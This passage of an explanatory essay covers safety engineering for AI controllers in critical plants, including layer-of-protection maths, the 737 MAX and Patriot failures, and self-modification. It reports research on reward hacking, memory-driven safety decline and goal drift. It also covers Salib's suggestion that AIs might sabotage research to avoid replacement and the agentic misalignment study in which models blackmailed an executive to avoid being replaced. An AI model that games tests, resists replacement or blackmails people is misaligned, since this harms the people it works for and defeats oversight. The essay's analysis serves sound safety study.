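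If the controller causes a loss of cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and each layer fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it, the accident rate is

$$f = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}\ \text{per year},$$

or one accident in 100,000 years. Across 1,000 such reactors, that would be one accident a century. The figures are invented for the example, but process engineers routinely make this kind of estimate, which they call layer of protection analysis.

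Like the earlier calculation for three plants, this one assumes that the failures are independent, so that the relief valve still works 99 times out of 100 when the controller and the trip have already failed.

An advantage of this method is that nobody has to understand the neural network. If the AI were ten times worse than expected and caused a loss of cooling every year, the layers would still hold the rate to one accident in 10,000 years. The engineer does need a rough estimate of how often the AI fails, though, and gathering enough operating records for one is slow. After $T$ years without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly failure rate is about $3/T$, so four years without a failure at a plant like Yokkaichi cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.75 a year.

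She also needs to know that the layers work. A safety device can break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until an emergency. If such hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test the device every $T$ years, the chance that it is broken when the plant needs it averages roughly

$$p \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With 0.02 faults a year and yearly tests, $p$ is 0.01 for each layer, as in the example. If the company tests only once every five years, $p$ rises to 0.05 and the accident rate rises to about one in 4,000 years. A switched-off layer has a $p$ of 1. With both layers off, as at Bhopal, every loss of cooling becomes an accident, and the example reactor would have an accident every ten years.

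### Safety functions without AI

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers three roles for AI: inside a safety function, as the controller of equipment that a separate non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The reactor with a temperature trip is an example of the second.

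In practice, the AI may move the coolant valve freely while the temperature stays below 95 °C. The trip has its own thermometer and a fixed temperature limit. If the reading passes that limit, the trip activates and locks the AI out until a person resets the trip. The AI must not be able to change the limit or reset the trip. Technicians can then test the trip by heating its thermometer, without running the AI.

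Sharma and Pursiainen pair this document with ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. They conclude that critical infrastructure should accept greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. But a technical report offers information and methods, not requirements that a plant must meet.

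The method also works better for some processes than for others, because it needs a simple sign of danger and a safe state that a simple device can reach. The reactor has both, since a vessel with no feed and plenty of cold liquid will usually settle down. An aircraft in the air cannot simply stop, and a dam in a flood may have no safe state. Opening the dam's gates floods the valley below, and closing them raises the lake until it may overflow, so a device that always did one or the other would sometimes make things worse.

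### The December 2025 guidance

Joint guidance published by CISA and its partner agencies in December 2025 gives similar advice for operational technology in general. It warns against letting large language models make safety decisions because they can be unreliable. They can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same readings might lead to different answers. The agencies are less categorical about other kinds of AI, but they say AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings.

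For data flows, they prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends selected data out to the AI and the AI gets no standing access to the plant's network. An intruder who takes over the AI therefore doesn't gain a permanent way in. This works for an AI that predicts when a generator will need repair, but less well for one with physical authority, because its commands have to travel into the plant. The owner must either run such an AI inside the plant's network or keep an inbound path open for it.

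Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. It also recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the faulty reading on both 737 MAX flights, because the sensor on the other side of the nose was working.

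The agencies also advise owners to decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI. But they warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Manual fallback could therefore become less dependable the longer the AI works well, which is a reason to keep a conventional controller ready as well.

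The document states that all of this is voluntary. It also notes that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet safety standards for critical infrastructure.

### The limits of human override

Law and guidance often treat a person as the last safeguard. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the European Union's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, but it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Oversight measures should include, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override.

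An override succeeds only if the person finishes in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

An attentive operator has a good chance of intervening in time if a reactor takes 40 minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, but no chance if an electrical disturbance spreads through a grid in milliseconds. The time available to 737 MAX pilots was between these extremes, and Boeing misjudged whether they could respond quickly enough.

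Boeing assumed, in line with official US guidance, that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator session that an engineer described in November 2012, one pilot did so with help from his colleague, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should put the failure in the most severe hazard category. The company classed it as "major", two steps lower, which did not require a second sensor. The House Committee found that the ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no sign that anyone had reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The international panel found no studies supporting the regulator's guidance on reaction times.

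The tests were also easier than the real emergency. Boeing made the stabiliser move in the simulator but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the left and right instruments disagree about speed and altitude. According to the NTSB, Boeing's tests included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it was allowed to. But AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators found that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations. The accounts may refer to different stages of the design, but neither suggests that a test crew faced all these problems at once.

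An override can work even under these conditions. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. The captain eventually flipped two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and flew to the destination adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

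The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches after the second MCAS movement. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows brief electric adjustments about half a minute before impact, suggesting that the motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS gave its final command. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference, summarises the official finding that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The inequality includes $t_{\text{recover}}$ because switching off a controller does not undo what it has already done.

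Two of the three crews that faced this fault failed. If crews failed only once in 100 times, like the layers in the reactor example, the probability of two or more failures in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400. Investigators know about these flights because of the crashes, so the sample is biased, but it gives no support for assuming that a surprised crew is as reliable as those layers.

An operator can still add a layer of protection when the process is slow. If the reactor heats up gradually enough for her to prevent nine out of ten accidents that would get past both other layers, she reduces the rate from one accident in 100,000 years to one in a million. If the vessel can burst two seconds after the first alarm, she can't act in time, so the rate stays the same.

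## What it means that a system cannot modify itself

The accident rate calculated for the reactor depended on the AI controller's failure rate. An engineer can estimate this rate from tests or operating records, but the estimate will be valid next year only if the controller still behaves as it did when she collected the data. Premise 2 is that it will, if it cannot modify itself. How far this is true depends on which changes count as self-modification.

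### Four levels of self-modification

A system modifies itself when it changes what determines its own later behaviour. This can happen at four levels, and an owner may forbid it at one level while allowing it at another.

| Level | Example at the reactor | What a ban removes | How to check the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network adjusts its own weights after each batch | Learning in service | Compare a fingerprint of the weights file with one taken at installation |
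| Memory | The controller stores notes on past batches and reads them before each command | Stored effects of earlier inputs | Give the running controller and a freshly started copy the same inputs, and compare their commands |
| Instructions and tools | The controller raises its own target temperature or adds a program to its toolkit | Changes to its task, limits and powers | Compare the files with the approved copies, and store them where the controller cannot write |
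| Successor systems | The controller trains its replacement or picks the training data | Influence over the next version | Trace who or what produced the new version's code and data |

Weights are the easiest to check if the plant holds the file. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from the whole file, and altering even one weight is practically certain to change it. A customer who rents a model over the internet cannot make this check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model without changing its name. It cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

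Such a customer can only test behaviour, and the results are noisy. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that repeating a question to the same version changed the answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. A real change smaller than that is hard to tell from chance.

A total ban on memory would rule out much ordinary equipment. Even a PID controller keeps a running total of past error. If the coolant valve sticks fully open for an hour, the vessel gets too cold, and the total can grow so large that the controller supplies too little coolant for some time after the valve is working again. Engineers handle this by capping the total. For most controllers, the useful rule therefore limits what the memory may hold and for how long.

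Instructions are easier to inspect than weights because people can read them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that people can also save versions of such text, compare them and restore an old one. But a one-line change can have a large effect that nobody foresees from reading it. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt raised the share of a model's explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

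Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar problem in the order of steps followed by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. An automatic search rearranged the steps to make the agent better at programming. In the winning arrangement, the agent made three separate attempts at each task and combined them. After this seemingly harmless change, the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer was sometimes the most harmful.

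To check a successor, the owner has to know where its training data came from, which programs helped write its code and who approved the result, because there is no single file to compare. This depends on record-keeping and permissions, which are easy to get wrong without noticing.

### Where the boundary is unclear

Suppose an operator shows a language model ten past reactor temperatures and the valve setting an expert chose for each, then asks for the setting for an eleventh temperature. The model may learn the expert's pattern from the examples even though its weights don't change. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) shows that running a model with such examples is mathematically equivalent to running it without them but with slightly different weights.

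The idea is visible in a single layer. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $a_0$ the signal that reaches it when the model reads only the question, and $a_1$ the signal when the model reads the examples too. Then

$$W a_1 = (W + \Delta W)\,a_0, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a_1 - a_0)\,a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2}.$$

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models. So a fingerprint check can show that the weights file is intact even though the model behaves as if someone had edited it. Unlike a real edit, $\Delta W$ depends on the question as well as the examples, and nobody stores it, so the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Learning in context becomes self-modification only if the system chooses text that it will read again later.

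A system that keeps notes does exactly that. If $m_t$ is the content of its notes at time $t$, the fixed controller becomes

$$u_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, o_t, u_t).$$

The weights $\theta$ never change, but the notes serve the same function as the changing weights in Worley's learning controller. They also increase the number of histories that testers would have to cover. A notebook with only 100 yes-or-no entries has about $10^{30}$ possible contents, and each could lead to a different response to the same temperature.

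A fixed model that writes and runs a separate program is harder to classify. A program that does a sum, returns the answer and stops is only a tool, like a calculator. But if the program keeps running and can move the coolant valve, the plant has a second controller that nobody tested, and a ban that covers only changes to the first controller's weights does not prevent this. The owner can identify which programs are able to send commands to the equipment and allow only approved ones to do so.

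Programs that a model saves and reuses are another risk. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and let them write a tool for it. They then set a similar job with a trap in it, such as an archive built to reach files outside its folder. Across eight leading models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second jobs on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without making a necessary check. A valve routine that a model wrote for small batches could likewise be unsafe if the model later reused it for a large one.

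In the last case, the operators change the model by retraining it on data from its own operation. The model has not modified itself, but its behaviour has shaped the data. A good controller keeps the reactor between 78 and 82 °C, so a year of its records may contain almost no readings above 90 °C. A network retrained only on those records may get better at saving coolant and worse at handling an emergency.

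Training on harmless-looking data can also make a model less safe. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of several models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model, even where the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Plant staff would normally choose the data themselves, so their results might be better. But a retrained controller is a new system under Premise 2, and the old test results do not cover it. The staff need to repeat the tests, including the simulated emergencies, and keep the old version ready, as the Yokkaichi plant did.

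### Drift while the weights stay fixed

By 2024, researchers had shown that feedback could change a model's behavior without any training. Wahi credits Pan and colleagues (2024) with showing that "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, can occur when the model reads feedback and revises its output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this can happen on social media, where an agent that works from its own earlier posts may make later ones more toxic to win more attention.

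*COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested often changed their programs to satisfy incorrect test results when they should have defended a correct answer. A longer search can make this problem worse. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between coding agents' success on the measured task and on the real one grew from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100. According to the paper, the early steps find most of the genuine improvements, so later steps increasingly select attempts that exploit the measure. This selection doesn't require any change in the weights.

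Memory allows such effects to last from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and store the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the stored strategies in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 per cent.

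In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. An inspector who tested the agent at round 50 would have passed it, so regular inspections are weak protection against a change that one event can set off. Clearing the memory protects better. In a related test with hand-written memories, the researchers found no unsafe answers from any model after removing the memories.

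Some kinds of accumulated text change a model more than others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model, 13.5 per cent after reading long texts, and 1.7 per cent after doing its own research. The debates were about safety and morals and the reading was about politics, so the topics may explain some of the difference, and a model's answers can vary by 1.7 per cent even when nothing happens between the two rounds of questions. More worryingly, GPT-5's choices of what to do shifted by 9.9 per cent after research, though its stated views had hardly moved, so an operator who checked for drift by asking the model questions would have missed most of it.

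Drift can also pass from one model to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to manage a simulated investment fund for maximum profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept following its instructions. The researchers then gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and told them to carry on. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

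In one version, several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the holdings that the previous model had bought for the wrong goal. The same problem could arise when a plant replaces a controller. Engineers might verify every weight of the new model, then have it read the old model's log and take over a half-full vessel at the wrong temperature.

These effects vary greatly in size between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked how coding assistants presented themselves over a session of 9,643 steps. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in identity and tone rather than safety. All of these experiments used language models on text and software tasks, and none tested a small network that reads a thermometer and moves a valve. Such a network cannot build up a bad habit if it stores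 nothing between readings. But a clock can be enough to make a controller drift, even one that has no stored notes and uses no AI.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery should have intercepted it but never fired. The Patriot's software was ordinary automation, not AI, and did not learn. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

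After the Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where it will be next and processes only signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. To turn the count into seconds it multiplied by 0.1, a number that never ends in binary, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest. According to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto page, the missing part was about 0.000000095. Over 100 hours, at ten counts a second, this comes to

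$$0.000000095 \times 10 \times 3600 \times 100 \approx 0.34\ \text{seconds}.$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO puts the shift in the range gate at 7 metres after one hour, 55 after eight hours and 687 after 100. Eight hours moved the gate by 20 per cent, and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had moved by 50 per cent. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, that happened after about

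$$8 \times \frac{50}{20} = 20\ \text{hours}.$$

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, against slower aircraft and cruise missiles. In terms of the four levels, the program could not rewrite itself, but it had memory in the form of a clock, and as the clock ran, the program reached a state that nobody had tested.

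Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, adds a detail that complicates the story. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, so nearly the same error should have affected both clock readings and cancelled out. It did not cancel because of an earlier software update. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but they failed to use it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If the pulses came at $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the old conversion ran slow by a fraction $\delta = 2^{-20}$, the computer calculated

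$$t_2 - t_1(1-\delta) = (t_2 - t_1) + \delta\,t_1,$$

and the extra term grows with the total running time. People had therefore introduced the fatal mismatch while trying to improve the system, and the software stayed fixed only between their updates.

Restarting the Patriot regularly would have prevented the failure, because each restart set its clock back to zero. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Three a day would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent, and the battery would have been off for at most four and a half minutes a day. The restarts would not have fixed the faulty arithmetic, but they would have cleared the error before it grew large.

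### The cost of slow correction

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. It had corrected software ready by 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the need to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

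The officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data with one line of arithmetic, and they could have sent a warning with that number without transporting anything. They also had a poor understanding of how soldiers used the system. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis used portable recorders, which is how the problem was discovered. Even with a better warning and better data, the 28 victims might still have died, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The death toll was also far below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

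A fixed AI controller has the same weakness, because it keeps its faults until somebody replaces it. Suppose engineers discover that the reactor's controller loses cooling once a year, not once in ten years as they had thought. They can expect about 0.03 losses of cooling before the fix if they install a corrected version within 10 days, but 0.5 if they wait six months for the next maintenance shutdown. The extra risk of an accident at one plant is small if both protection layers are working, but close to an even chance if they are off.

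An AI that was allowed to repair itself might correct a fault in minutes, but nobody would have tested the corrected controller, and at Dhahran a well-meant correction let the clock error through. The Army also had to shut each battery down for one or two hours to install new software, which it did six times during the conflict. A plant can reduce the risk of waiting for a fix in other ways. It can clear the controller's memory on a schedule, or switch to a conventional controller as soon as someone finds a fault and use it until the new version has been tested.

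### Salib's argument that AI would avoid self-improvement

People who worry about existential catastrophe are mostly concerned with successor systems. In the classic account, an AI that becomes able to improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The improved version then does the same, until nobody can control the result. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), by a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that such systems would usually have good reasons not to improve themselves. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

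His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, and because training rewarded the bending, it learns to pursue bending. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to pursue casting. The two would then compete for metal, and the successor would win. The first AI can't avoid this by copying its goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. Exact copies of the first AI would not be safe for it either, if each cared only about the metal it bent itself.

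The mismatch between reward and learned goal has occurred in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half of them were useless.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. He expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that followed this order would recognise the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for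 a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have a say. He thinks a handful of such systems could also stop one another from self-improving, perhaps by revealing their code.

If Salib is right, a ban on self-improvement would help least in the case that worries people most, a highly capable AI with goals of its own, because that AI would choose not to improve itself anyway. The ban would still matter for an AI that could not see the risk or had already solved alignment. It would also keep nearly all its value against ordinary accidents, because Salib's argument excludes systems that have no model of their own goals, such as a network that controls a valve. The Patriot's clock and the refund agent's memory changed later behaviour without any system deciding to improve itself.

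His argument is weakest where it moves from recognising a risk to acting on it. He notes that language models can readily explain why a more powerful AI might threaten a weaker one. But Shao and colleagues found that models often fail to act, unprompted, on risks they can recognise. They hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools for themselves. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the time, but 69.0 per cent when told to assess safety first. Evidently it could detect many of the dangers but did not usually check for them. An AI that changed itself through many small additions of this kind might never compare the end result with its present goals.

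Salib also concedes that people may build more powerful AI even if existing systems would prefer that they didn't, and may do so using narrow tools that have no goals to protect. He suggests that AI systems might then sabotage the research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. A plant owner would therefore have a reason not to rely on an AI's reluctance to change, because a capable controller that resisted changing itself could also resist engineers trying to replace it with a corrected version.

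## Unintended behaviour in a model that never changes

If the engineers rule out every kind of self-modification, the reactor controller stays the system they tested, as Premise 2 says. This makes the reactor safer only if the tests showed how the controller behaves.

Unintended behaviour, which researchers often call "emergent", is behaviour that nobody designed and that testing did not show. A single controller can behave this way even if nobody has tampered with it. It may meet conditions unlike those in its training, its training may have rewarded the wrong thing, or it may have learned a wrong goal that led to the same behaviour as the right one during training. Several systems can also produce unintended behaviour together, and an attacker can plant a fault on purpose.

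### Conditions unlike those of training

A fixed controller responds to the same readings in the same way, but the readings it gets in service may differ from those it got in testing. If $p(o)$ is the share of decisions at which the controller reads $o$, and $f_\theta(o)$ is the chance that it then responds dangerously, its failure rate per decision is

$$F = \sum_o p(o)\,f_\theta(o).$$

A model whose weights never change can still start to fail more often, because the mix of inputs it receives can change. Suppose a controller fails once in a million decisions when the coolant is at its normal temperature, but once in ten when the coolant is unusually warm. If the coolant was unusually warm in one of every 100,000 test decisions, the estimated failure rate from testing would be about 2 in a million. If the cooling tower then ages and the coolant is unusually warm in one of every 1,000 decisions,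 the failure rate rises to about 100 in a million.

In *PC-Gym*, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers on simulated chemical processes, including a stirred tank much like the reactor in this example. One controller handled a jump in the inlet temperature to 363 K (90 °C). When the inlet temperature jumped to 375 K (102 °C), outside the training range, the controller overreacted and the tank temperature spiked.

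Ordinary feedback can make a learned controller more robust. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) compared a purely learned reactor controller with one that had a PID loop built in. Both faced a change in the feed that they could not observe and that lay outside their training. The purely learned controller tracked its set point poorly both before and after the change, while the one with the PID loop tracked it well. A PID loop responds to the error whatever its cause, so the cause does not need to have appeared in training.

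Many robot arms now run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on a standard set of simulated tasks and varied seven things, among them the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting position. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that had scored above 90 per cent did far worse when the testers moved the objects. On one group of tasks, two of the three models never succeeded after the move, and the third succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

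Newer models do better but still have weak spots. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks and about 80 per cent of the altered ones. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time under new lighting but 61 per cent when the arm started from a different position. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2 per cent on the standard tasks and 87.8 per cent on the altered ones, but 60.9 per cent with a shifted camera. A competing model scored about 15 points higher with the shifted camera, so weak spots vary between models, and a buyer cannot infer them from the headline score.

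Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect for a reactor controller than for a robot with a camera, because the controller reads only a few numbers. The plant can check each number against the range that training covered and switch to a conventional control loop when one falls outside it. This check would have caught the inlet temperature of 375 K, but it can miss an unfamiliar combination of readings that are each within range. Ten instruments with ten bands each give $10^{10}$ combinations, and a simulated reactor that tried a new one every second would take more than 300 years to cover them all.

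### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

A controller can also fail under conditions that it met many times in training, if the training score was wrong. Suppose the engineers score the reactor controller by its average distance from 80 °C over a batch of 1,000 minutes. Controller A is one degree off throughout, so its average error is 1. Controller B holds exactly 80 °C for 990 minutes and lets the vessel reach 100 °C for the other ten, so its average error is

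$$\frac{990 \times 0 + 10 \times 20}{1000} = 0.2.$$

Training would favour B because the engineers scored the average, even though they cared about the peak. B took the vessel past the 95 °C at which the temperature trip should act.

Researchers have studied this problem on several simulated control tasks, including one in which the controller gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the flawed score for this task puts the cost of insulin and hospital visits first, while the proper one measures the risk to the patient's health. The task resembles the reactor because insulin lowers blood sugar as coolant lowers temperature, and both cost money.

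*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a controller trained to maximise the flawed cost score. That score had looked like a reasonable substitute for the health score because the two rose and fell together under an ordinary dosing policy. After training, the controller typically left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, and keeping its choice of doses close to the ordinary policy's was not enough to prevent this. A filter that checks whether each valve command looks normal could miss the same kind of fault at the reactor, because small differences in the commands can add up to a very different temperature.

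In another task, the controller operates driverless cars trying to join a motorway. The flawed score differs from the proper one only in using average speed instead of commuting time (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). The trained cars block the on-ramp, so traffic already on the motorway keeps moving at full speed, but nobody else can get on.

A third controller waters tomatoes, but it can also receive the maximum score by reaching a sprinkler that only makes them look watered. The reactor could have a similar flaw if its thermometer sat too close to the cooling jacket. The controller could then score well by chilling the thermometer while the middle of the vessel stayed hot.

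Engineers have a good chance of finding such faults before installation, because the faults appear in ordinary simulated runs. But engineers have to measure the outcome they care about, such as the peak temperature in the middle of the vessel. If they test the faulty controller with the same score they used in training, it will score well and pass.

### Goals learned wrongly

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training score rewards the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the AI player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere,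 the AI generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

They call this goal misgeneralisation. No test with the coin at the right-hand end could have exposed the fault, because going right and getting the coin earn the same points there. The experiment with keys and chests that Salib describes comes from the same paper.

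A similar problem could arise in the reactor. In a sealed vessel, pressure and temperature rise and fall together, so a network that learns to hold the pressure steady gets the same score in training as one that learns to hold the temperature steady. If a seal then starts to leak, the pressure drops while the temperature is still 80 °C, and the network that learned to hold the pressure steady closes the coolant valve to bring it back up. The vessel gets hotter, even though the network controls the valve skilfully and the thermometer reads correctly throughout.

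Langosco and colleagues suggest that skilfully pursuing a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a system can use its skill to reach very bad states. A controller that moves the valve at random will probably alarm an operator sooner. The separate temperature trip would still stop the overheating reactor at 95 °C.

A small change to the training data can fix the fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the AI went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough for the AI to find coins anywhere. Training on a few simulated leaks might likewise fix the fault in the reactor's AI, but the engineers would first have to think of leaks, or at least of varying pressure and temperature separately.

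Random variation does not always work, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why. Training usually maximises the average score. If one simulated batch in 10,000 has a leak, a controller that handles all the leaks badly loses almost nothing on average, so training may never correct it. The paper recommends minimising the worst shortfall instead:

$$\min_\pi \max_e \left[V^*(e) - V(\pi,e)\right],$$

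where $V(\pi,e)$ is what controller $\pi$ scores in situation $e$ and $V^*(e)$ is the best possible score there. A single badly handled leak then dominates the training. In small grid-world games, methods of this kind resisted wrong goals better than random variation did, though they did not always find the best controller. They also search only among the situations that the simulator can produce.

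Researchers are also trying to predict wrong goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AI agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It offers a method for predicting how an agent will behave in those environments from how it was trained, and the method fits these results well. If it also worked for industrial controllers, engineers could look for wrong goals before installing a controller.

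Robots learn the wrong cue in a similar way. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot on one instruction with the camera at viewpoint A and another with the camera at viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first, because it had learned to go by the camera angle and ignore the words. In simulation, three leading models told to put a spoon on a towel consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of their training data. Fei and colleagues also found that robot models tended to ignore their instructions completely.

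Xing and colleagues derive how strongly such a false cue is tied to the real one. If the training data come from two sources that do not overlap, the link between the relevant factor (the instruction) and the irrelevant one (the viewpoint), on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ measures in bits how much the two factors vary within the two sources. With one viewpoint and one instruction per source, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common instructions in each, $C$ is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. A company that trains one controller on records from two plants should therefore want plenty of variety within each plant's records. Otherwise the network may learn to recognise the plant and not the state of the reactor.

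Wrongly learned goals are also an argument against fixed models. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the altered levels, without any information about its score there, correctly went for the coin. A fixed controller cannot correct its goal this way, but it also avoids the untested changes that come with learning while in use.

### The agentic misalignment study

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic misalignment*, a study of how 16 language models from several developers behave when an assigned goal conflicts with their operator's plans. The researchers gave each model a goal, such as promoting American interests, and control of a fictional company's email account. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction and would replace the model that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude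 Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

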